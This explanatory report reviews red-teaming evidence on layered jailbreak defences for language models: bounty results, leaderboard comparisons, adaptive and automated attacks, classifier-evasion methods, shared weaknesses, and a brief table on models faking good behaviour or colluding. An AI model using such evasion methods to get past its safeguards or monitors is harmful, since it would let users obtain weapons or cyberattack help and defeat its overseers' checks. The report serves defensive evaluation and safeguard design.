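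A single harmful answer could be wrong, vague or no better than a textbook. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it is one strategy that works on most of the harmful questions in a domain. Even then, real-world harm requires someone to carry out the instructions successfully. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't tell a correct answer from one that only sounds plausible would need reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them.

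### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic put its unusually strict 2025 prototype through a long red-teaming test. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, ranging from professors and experienced red-teamers to motivated beginners. It estimates that 183 actively participated, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attack, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic calibrated that estimate on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

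Participants had to find one strategy that would get all ten weapons questions answered. An answer counted if it earned at least half the typical score of a helpful-only model. Anthropic described the system's design to participants and offered up to $15,000 per report. For most of the program, it also let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine had answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report had answers to more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because of the software fault that let extra tokens through after a block.

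Single harmful answers were much more common. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, and four contained an answer to the hardest. Anthropic doubts that many of these answers were as useful as their scores imply, because participants could raise a score by getting the model to write at great length or by asking a milder version of the question.

The company also roughly estimated how far partial success would get an attacker. It treated the best participant's record as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a longer process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the steps aren't independent for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, since a strategy that works on one question works on most of the others. The estimate therefore applies only to attackers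 who haven't found one, and it doesn't measure how hard one is to find.

### A week open to the public

In February 2025, Anthropic put a classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants worked for a total of about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days.

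Four participants beat the pipeline in the sense that they got the answers, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was borderline because it involved feeding the model parts of an answer and making substantial changes for some questions. The other two did not meet the contest's definition. The distinction matters for future attacks because a universal jailbreak can be reused on new questions, but it matters less for someone who already has the answers.

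The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. But a well-funded attacker would have much longer than a week.

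### Serious failures per attempt

For its 2026 paper, Anthropic ran similar bounty programs on four classifier designs. It counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
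| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest design got the model to answer all eight questions. The red-teamers estimated that these four took an average of 27 hours. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest design and found no attack that did so. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

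The steady improvement down the table is uncertain because the counts are small. If the newest design were as vulnerable as the oldest, we would expect 198,000 attempts to find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest design's rate, which is harder to explain by chance. The rates may also differ because Anthropic changed the questions and payments between programs, and because the designs guarded different models.

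No attack in the bounty program got fully detailed answers to all the questions from the third design, the small classifier followed by a large one. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The program had tested the system only against its own participants, and more skilled attackers with better tools got further.

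Government testers have also kept breaking systems, but more slowly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that testers broke every system they tried, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't much harder to break, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

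By June 2026, the US government, the UK institute, private companies and Anthropic's own staff had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company added that someone would probably find one eventually.

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing and with its own automated red-teaming systems. Replaying old jailbreaks is a good way to catch fixes that have stopped working, but it doesn't reliably predict what a new attacker will find.

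### Ten tries instead of one

Many published tests send each prompt in a fixed set only once. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured how much such tests overstate a defense's strength. They protected two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on 300 harmful behaviors. In one condition, they used a single benchmark prompt for each behavior. In the other, a language model acted as the attacker and had up to ten tries per behavior, rewriting its prompt after each failure.

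The input step of their layered defense marks the user's message as data rather than instructions and adds a safety reminder. In the output step, the guarded model rereads its reply in a fresh context and replaces it with a refusal if it seems harmful. The table compares the full defense with the marking alone and the reminder alone.

| Defense | Qwen, one fixed prompt | Qwen, ten tries | Llama, one fixed prompt | Llama, ten tries |
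|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Message marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen, the layered defense cut successful attacks by 71% in the fixed test but by only 39% when the attacker could try again. On Llama, the two simpler defenses looked equally good in the fixed test, but with ten tries one let through almost twice as many attacks as the other.

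Most of the increase came from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 behaviors, an attacker that could read Qwen's replies beat the layered defense on 48. An attacker that learned only that each attempt had failed still beat it on 41, and the difference could be due to chance. Hiding the reasons for a refusal would therefore not have helped much.

Attackers given ten tries per request succeeded at least once on 45.0% of requests. If every request had the same 9.7% chance of success on each try, ten independent tries would succeed on about 64% of them (1 − 0.903¹⁰). A lower figure is expected when requests differ in difficulty. Ten tries is also a small number, so a more persistent attacker would probably do better.

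Adding the output check helped more than adding a second input defense. With both input defenses, 18.3% of the fixed attacks on Qwen succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 20.3% that succeeded with the better one alone. Adding the output check lowered the rate to 9.7%. Both input defenses depend on the model continuing to obey an added instruction, and they failed on many of the same requests. When the adaptive attacker got a behavior past one of them, it also got that behavior past the other in 73% of cases.

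But the output check, like answer-then-check training, relies on the guarded model's own judgment. This may be why the layered defense held up much better on Llama than on Qwen. Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test a separately trained output classifier, so their figures are a poor guide to how commercial pipelines would perform.

In an earlier version of the defense, a classifier decided which prompts needed protection. It passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. This weakness matters for any pipeline that closely checks only suspicious messages. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier and protected every request instead.

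That decision contributed to more refusals of legitimate requests. On harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, false refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The input step caused most of them. The output check caused only 4 of the defended Llama's 64 false refusals.

### Four companies' models under the same attacks

Developers usually test their own safeguards, each in a different way, which makes companies hard to compare. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer assemble another 500.

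The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each of the five domains. Testing every combination on every request was impractical, so the researchers worked in stages. A combination that worked on at least half of 8 requests in a domain moved on to 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, it moved on to the full 72. They called it a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

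| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, put the estimated cost at only $24 in cyber, Grok's weakest domain. All of these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound derived from a search that found nothing, so an attacker who spent that much would not necessarily succeed.

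Newer models were not always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, though, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had none in any domain.

A reply counted as a successful attack only if three automated checks agreed that it complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful details. Compared with human judgments of 600 replies, the checks wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76%, just above the threshold. Many jailbreaks passed the threshold on Grok, which suggests that the misses were concentrated in particular kinds of reply. Even so, the checks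 may have excluded a few jailbreaks that should have counted.

Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic and OpenAI began deploying on a large scale in 2025. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because the researchers attacked each product from outside, where a refusal by the model and a block by a classifier both count as a failed attack. They also compared only four companies, which differ in both how they train their models and which classifiers they add.

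The main limitation of FAR.AI's tests is that every attack was fixed in advance. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to a particular target because they cost much more to run, although it notes that they can be especially effective against the best-protected models. Bayoumi and colleagues' results show how much this omission can matter. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found the same contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks on two of the models that FAR.AI had been unable to break. Across 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, disguising the text almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

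Researchers have also defeated safeguards with automated attacks. In 2025, Ian McKenzie and colleagues got harmful answers to 71% of catastrophic-risk requests from an open pipeline that conventional attacks had never beaten. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues automatically defeated the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about $330 and 660,000 queries, and GPT-5's input classifier for about $210 and 800,000 queries. Their attacks raised many flags, but the accounts they used were exempt from bans.

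### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Developers had reason to hope that successful attacks would do limited damage, because elaborate jailbreaks can make a model worse at the task. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, and Claude Opus 4's lower science scores were an example of it. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were accurate, so a large jailbreak tax would make its results less alarming.

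Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the jailbreak tax, the drop in performance that a jailbreak causes, on five Claude models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Experienced red-teamers had developed most of the jailbreaks against real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

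Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to think as long as possible. Much of the difference came from how well the models handled complicated disguises, some of which Haiku could not decode at all. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker may get better help from a strong jailbroken model than from a weaker one that answers freely.

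The most worrying attacks evade the classifiers and leave the model's ability mostly intact. Zhu and colleagues tested the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on 25 harmful biology prompts. It got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the guarded model, and reduced Opus 4.6's benchmark scores by only 2%. Some complex ciphers also evaded the classifier more than half the time, but they reduced the models' ability by about a third.

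Harder tasks may still carry a larger tax. The models lost an average of 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. Multiple-choice questions are a weak stand-in for a long laboratory project, so the small losses on them don't establish how useful a jailbroken model would be in practice. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

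### A bypass that took two models offline

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

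A safeguard failure led to the order. Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found the previously described way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and written code showing how to exploit one. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* also attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak.

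Anthropic considers the technique a minor jailbreak because it unlocked only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in judging the failure minor. It also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing center had examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

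The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. However, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Part of the dispute arose because the industry has no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that the result wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

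- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

On such a scale, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point even though it reliably got past a safeguard. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could score high on the first two points and still be too hard for most people to find.

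None of these tests measures harm itself. Timm and colleagues cite reports that lone attackers have used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, that a terrorist group has used them in its operations, and that states have used them in cyberattacks. Such a case is a pipeline failure only if the user had to get past a pipeline, and some of the help may have come from ordinary questions that no safeguard was meant to stop. An attacker stopped by one pipeline may also switch to another company's model. FAR.AI estimates that someone with its tools who failed against Fable 5 could have found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58.

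## What shared causes weaken both layers, and what can remove them?

Some of developers' design choices leave both layers likely to miss the same requests. The resulting weaknesses are what Reason calls latent conditions. They lie dormant until an attack, so developers can look for them beforehand.

### A block that came too late

The bug bounty for Anthropic's prototype classifiers provides the clearest example of a latent condition. One participant's report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a programming error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 English words, reach participants after a flag.

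The error mattered only once an attack had got the model to write something dangerous, because a few more words of a refusal are no use to an attacker. Tests of the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed the error, since the classifier's verdicts were right. A second output classifier might not have helped either if it relied on the same software to stop the text.

Anthropic concluded that red-teamers should attack the software that runs the classifiers as well as the classifiers themselves. Some text can also leak without any error, because an output classifier often needs to read part of a reply before it can recognize harm. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) warn in *STACK* that attackers might piece together the openings of several blocked replies.

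This flaw disabled one layer but did not affect the model's refusals. The conditions in the next table can weaken both layers at once. We have good evidence that most of these conditions exist, but only indirect evidence that they make the two layers miss the same requests.

| Shared cause | Documented | Inferred | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Anthropic fine-tuned its prototype classifiers from the model they guarded | The classifiers missed some requests because the model did | Build classifiers from a different model |
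| Same policy or synthetic data | One set of rules and one helpful-only model produced the classifiers' synthetic examples | Refusal training based on the same material would have the same gaps | Use separate data and have outsiders write test requests |
| Check that relies on the guarded model | On Llama-2, a probe mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway | Commercial probes overlap with refusals in the same way | Add a classifier that reads only text |
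| View of one conversation | Innocent-looking questions drew hazardous information past a model and its filter | Attackers can do the same to commercial products | Monitor accounts over time |
| Same benchmarks and graders | In one study, Llama Guard both rewarded a model in training and graded it | A grader's mistakes can hide the same weakness in both layers | Use several graders and compare them with people |

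### One model, one policy, one set of examples

A classifier built from the model it guards starts with that model's knowledge and misunderstandings. If the model doesn't recognize a dangerous chemical under an unusual name, the classifier may not either. Anthropic built its prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their successors from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The successors did better, but Anthropic had also changed the rules, the training data and the thresholds, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the base model.

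Other evidence suggests the base model matters less than one might expect. McKenzie and colleagues compared ShieldGemma with a classifier they made by prompting Google's Gemma 2 with instructions and examples. Both come from the same 9-billion-parameter model. Conventional attacks got past ShieldGemma but never got past the prompted classifier on a set of unambiguously dangerous requests.

Classifiers from different companies can also have the same weakness. The team developed an attack against classifiers built on Alibaba's Qwen3, then tried it on a pipeline whose classifiers used Google's Gemma 2, where it worked on 33% of the dangerous requests. In Yang's tests of agent monitors, judges from different companies likewise gave little extra protection. Using a different base model is a reasonable precaution, but a developer shouldn't expect much from it alone.

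A shared policy is harder to avoid, because a company wants its model and its classifiers to agree on what is allowed. If the policy omits a danger, neither layer is trained to handle it. Anthropic notes that examples generated from one set of rules can train several kinds of safeguard, including activation probes. This saves work, but every safeguard trained on those examples could have the same gaps. Anthropic also took the forbidden requests for its automated red-teaming from this synthetic data, so the tests were unlikely to reveal a topic that the data had missed.

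Even a complete policy leaves doubt about dual-use questions. Timm and colleagues had two experts rate each of 180 technical requests on whether it was scientifically reasonable and whether it was dangerous beyond ordinary dual-use concerns. The experts disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures can also be used in teaching or industry. A developer still has to label such requests, and if the model and the classifier learn from the same doubtful labels, they will probably make the same mistakes.

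OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to avoid shared weaknesses. Separate training may not be enough, since students in Knight and Leveson's experiment wrote versions of the same program independently and still made some of the same mistakes. Test requests written by people who have seen neither the policy nor the training data could reveal gaps that both layers share.

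### Checks that depend on the guarded model

Timm and colleagues recommend activation probes partly because they draw on the model's own understanding of the reply. A model that answers in code has to work out what the code means, so a probe might detect harm that a text filter misses. But relying on activations also makes probes less independent of the model's trained dispositions, because anything that distorts the activations could weaken the model's refusals and mislead the probe at the same time. McKenzie and colleagues cite experiments by Luke Bailey and others in which attacks evaded probes by disguising the activations.

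The dependence is stronger when the guarded model checks its own replies, as in answer-then-check training. A separate text classifier reduces it, but only for the exchanges the classifier receives. In Anthropic's 2026 design, the probe sends it only about 5.5% of exchanges. Anthropic could estimate how much the probe misses by also running the classifier on a random sample of the rest.

Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring the reasoning that a model writes before its reply. A harmful plan may appear plainly in the reasoning even when the reply is encoded. Developers also don't need to train models to follow users' style instructions in their hidden reasoning, and leaving out that training gives attackers less control over the reasoning.

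### One conversation at a time

More accurate layers wouldn't stop an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, because neither layer receives enough information to recognize the task. Timm and colleagues advise developers to give filters the conversation history. That helps when the attacker asks the questions in one conversation, but not when they are spread over several conversations or accounts.

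Monitoring accounts over time should work best against attacks that need many attempts. Ordinary accounts, which are not exempt from bans, might not have lasted long enough to finish the 660,000-query attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers.

Quieter attacks are harder to catch through account monitoring. In the transfer experiment with Qwen3 and Gemma 2, McKenzie and colleagues prepared the attack on their own pipeline and then needed at most 40 tries per request on the target. They expect monitoring to be less likely to detect this. There is little public evidence on how many attackers account monitoring stops, because the companies that run it hold most of the data.

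### Benchmarks and graders

Developers tend to fix the weaknesses their tests reveal. If they use the same benchmark to improve both refusals and classifiers, both layers may stay weak on whatever the benchmark leaves out.

Automated grading can also hide weaknesses. In FAR.AI's tests of four companies' models, all three automated graders ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, and their checklists of harmful details came from answers by a single jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The graders missed about a third of the successful attacks in biology but 11.4% in cyber, so a developer who relied on them would underestimate its models' weaknesses most in biology. These miss rates are based on labels from red-teamers who were not specialists in weapons or biology and could have missed errors that an expert would catch.

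Text that misleads the output classifier under test can also mislead the grader that scores the replies. McKenzie and colleagues therefore removed this text before grading, because otherwise their test might have counted some successful attacks as failures.

### Reasons to expect separate failures

The two layers will probably also fail on different requests. Many jailbreaks exploit the guarded model's training to be helpful and follow instructions, but a classifier only has to label text, without satisfying the user or following the instructions in the conversation. It also doesn't write the reply, so an attacker can't exploit a tendency to finish a harmful answer that opens by agreeing to help.

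But most classifiers are language models, and text can mislead them too, as it did all five existing classifiers in the 2024 bomb-making study.

Giving a classifier more context also exposes it to more of what the attacker wrote. McKenzie and colleagues left the user's message out of their output check so that wording that fooled the input classifier couldn't also fool the output check. Anthropic included the user's message in its 2026 exchange classifier, and serious vulnerabilities per attempt fell by more than half. At least in that system, the extra information seems to have helped more than keeping the checks separate would have.

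### Does a strong classifier weaken refusal training?

A developer with a strong classifier might also put less effort into training refusals. People become less careful when they rely on another check, as the less experienced nurses did in the simulated double-checks. Similarly, the Therac-25's manufacturer removed hardware safeguards because it trusted the software.

The evidence that AI developers do this is weak. Anthropic relies on classifiers to stop some cybersecurity work, but deliberately, so that vetted users of Claude Mythos can still do that work. The early GPT-6.2 Astra had weaker refusals on one biology test, but SecureBio's results don't show what caused them.

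Other evidence suggests the opposite. OpenAI's 2025 account of layered cybersecurity protection included monitoring, access controls, and training models to refuse or respond safely. GPT-6 Astra later refused far more of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests than its predecessor, although OpenAI also protected it with classifiers and probes.

Neglect of a model's trained refusals would be hard to detect from tests of the whole pipeline, so developers should also test each new model with its classifiers off. Requiring a minimum score on that test would make it harder for refusals to weaken unnoticed.

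### Seven techniques, seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, took a more theoretical approach to shared causes. They asked whether each of seven ways of making advanced AI safe would be vulnerable to seven conditions. They were concerned with catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't share human goals, rather than with users misusing a chatbot.

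Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from AI feedback (RLAIF) also train today's models to refuse. The other five techniques are less familiar:

- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two models argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns in a model's activations
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals
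- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains them on the combined results

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | Safety is costly | Abilities grow very far or suddenly | Model fakes good behavior early | AI systems collude | Narrow training causes broad misbehavior | Checking is as hard as doing | Training generalizes badly |
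|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

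Dung and Mai conclude that the cheap techniques in current use share most of their weaknesses, so stacking them adds less safety than it seems to. In their example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures always coincide. They recommend prioritizing techniques that fail differently from the leading ones, even if those techniques are less reliable individually. Littlewood and Miller's model of software failures supports this idea, within limits.

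The general argument is sound, but the table is weak evidence about how strongly failures correlate. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail independently. Suppose the condition is always present and each technique independently fails 10% of the time. Both fail together 1% of the time, so the shared condition adds no correlation. Now suppose the condition is present half the time, and each technique independently fails 20% of the time when it is present and never otherwise. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, but both fail together 2% of the time. The table can't distinguish these cases because its yes-or-no entries leave out how often a condition occurs and how likely each technique is to fail when it does.

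The number of shared weaknesses also depends on how broadly one defines them. "Training generalizes badly" covers so many possible problems that its appearance in six of the seven rows is unsurprising. Some table entries also differ from the paper's text. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. They write that Scientist AI is vulnerable to growing abilities, but mark this as unclear in the table. They call the analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

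Dung and Mai set monitoring aside, so the table has no row for a classifier, but we can add one by extending their reasoning. Like RLHF, a classifier has to generalize from its training and depends on harm being easier to recognize than to produce, so the two share at least those weaknesses. But fine-tuning that makes the guarded model misbehave would leave a separate text classifier unchanged. This suggests that the two layers' weaknesses partly overlap, though this reasoning doesn't show by how much.

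### Hiding which layer blocked a request

An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt can work on the layers one at a time. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote their paper, the API for Claude Opus 4 showed which component had blocked a query. With GPT-5, attackers could infer this from indirect signs over several queries.

In McKenzie and colleagues' own pipeline, attacks succeeded on 71% of dangerous requests when the attacker had this information. The transferred attack, which was meant to work without it, succeeded on 33%. The two attacks also worked in different ways, so the difference does not isolate the effect of hiding the information. To save time, the team selected the transferred attack by testing it on each component separately, which a real attacker might not be able to do. They expect this attack to fail against products that check replies as the model writes them,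 so the 33% would probably not carry over to those products.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), a summary for general readers, advises companies to give every rejection the same format and response time. For example, the guarded model could write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision, and the pipeline could run its remaining checks after one had been triggered. This would add little computation, since few ordinary requests trigger a check.

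Hiding whether the model or a classifier blocked a request should help most against attackers who take on one layer at a time. It may do little against those who keep rewriting the whole prompt. In Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment, an attacker that learned only that each attempt had failed did almost as well as one that could read the replies. Hiding the source of a block also hurts legitimate users. A biologist who can't tell which layer stopped a harmless question will find it harder to report the mistake.

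McKenzie and colleagues also advise companies not to publish their production classifiers or closely related models, because attackers could practice on them. They expect classifiers to resist transferred attacks better if developers train them on private data or build them from an unpublished base model. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

### Bug bounties and incident reports

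Outside testers have found weaknesses that developers missed, including the 128-token flaw and the way around Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards. In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reports that it found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks.

A report of an attack leads to a fix for one weakness, and the fix may cause new problems, such as the extra false alarms from Anthropic's new cyber classifier for Fable 5. To find a latent condition, a developer also has to ask why every layer let the attack through and whether the same cause could let other attacks through.

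Many researchers may never report the weaknesses they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe nondisclosure agreements that keep weaknesses secret and reporting channels that differ between companies. They also argue that companies have an incentive to play down how severe the weaknesses are. Researchers may not know whether they have legal protection, because probing for harmful answers violates usage policies and companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard security channels. Barton-Cooper writes partly from experience. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models before release, so he knows the problem well but also has an interest in better access for testers.

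Companies have begun to write incident reporting into their policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers detecting, investigating and externally reporting incidents, and its November 2026 account of managing frontier risk has a section on incident response and disclosure. Such policies help other developers only if the reports explain the cause in enough detail for those developers to check their own systems. Someone also has to act on the reports, as the UK's repeated vincristine accidents showed.

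### A minimum standard for safeguards

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, is meant to set a common minimum for protection against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. To meet it, a model's safeguards must prevent every known or easily found version of a set of common jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with these harms.

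Of the set's 67 building blocks, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something to it (such as a false claim of authority), 17 change its form, and 6 are follow-up messages. They combine in more than 100 million ways, of which FAR.AI tested 1,500. A sample that small can miss a great deal, but it seems to reveal which areas are weakest. For the two models that FAR.AI could break, random combinations and an expert's combinations gave nearly the same ranking of weak spots across models and domains (a rank correlation of 0.93). Cheap automated tests could therefore show a developer which areas its experts should examine.

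The standard specifies results and leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. FAR.AI separately recommends most of the remedies above: independent filters on inputs and outputs, monitors for reasoning and activations, and tests that combine several attack techniques. It also recommends training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't remove the safety rules just by telling the model to drop them.

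FAR.AI attacks each product from outside, so its tests can catch failures that the layers share, whatever the cause. But the tests can't identify the cause, and they leave out attacks that adapt to a particular target. They also don't measure false refusals, so a company could do well by blocking nearly every question about chemistry. FAR.AI says that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but that a model that fails lacks protection other companies already have.

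*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* goes further and states that every weakness the tests found belongs to a known class of attack for which defenses exist. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. The strong results for Claude and GPT models fit the claim that known defenses would be enough, but FAR.AI has not added its recommended safeguards to a weak model and repeated the attacks. The tests also can't show which change closed Grok's biology gap between versions 4.3 and 4.5.

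The standard also has no official status. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, the field still has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.
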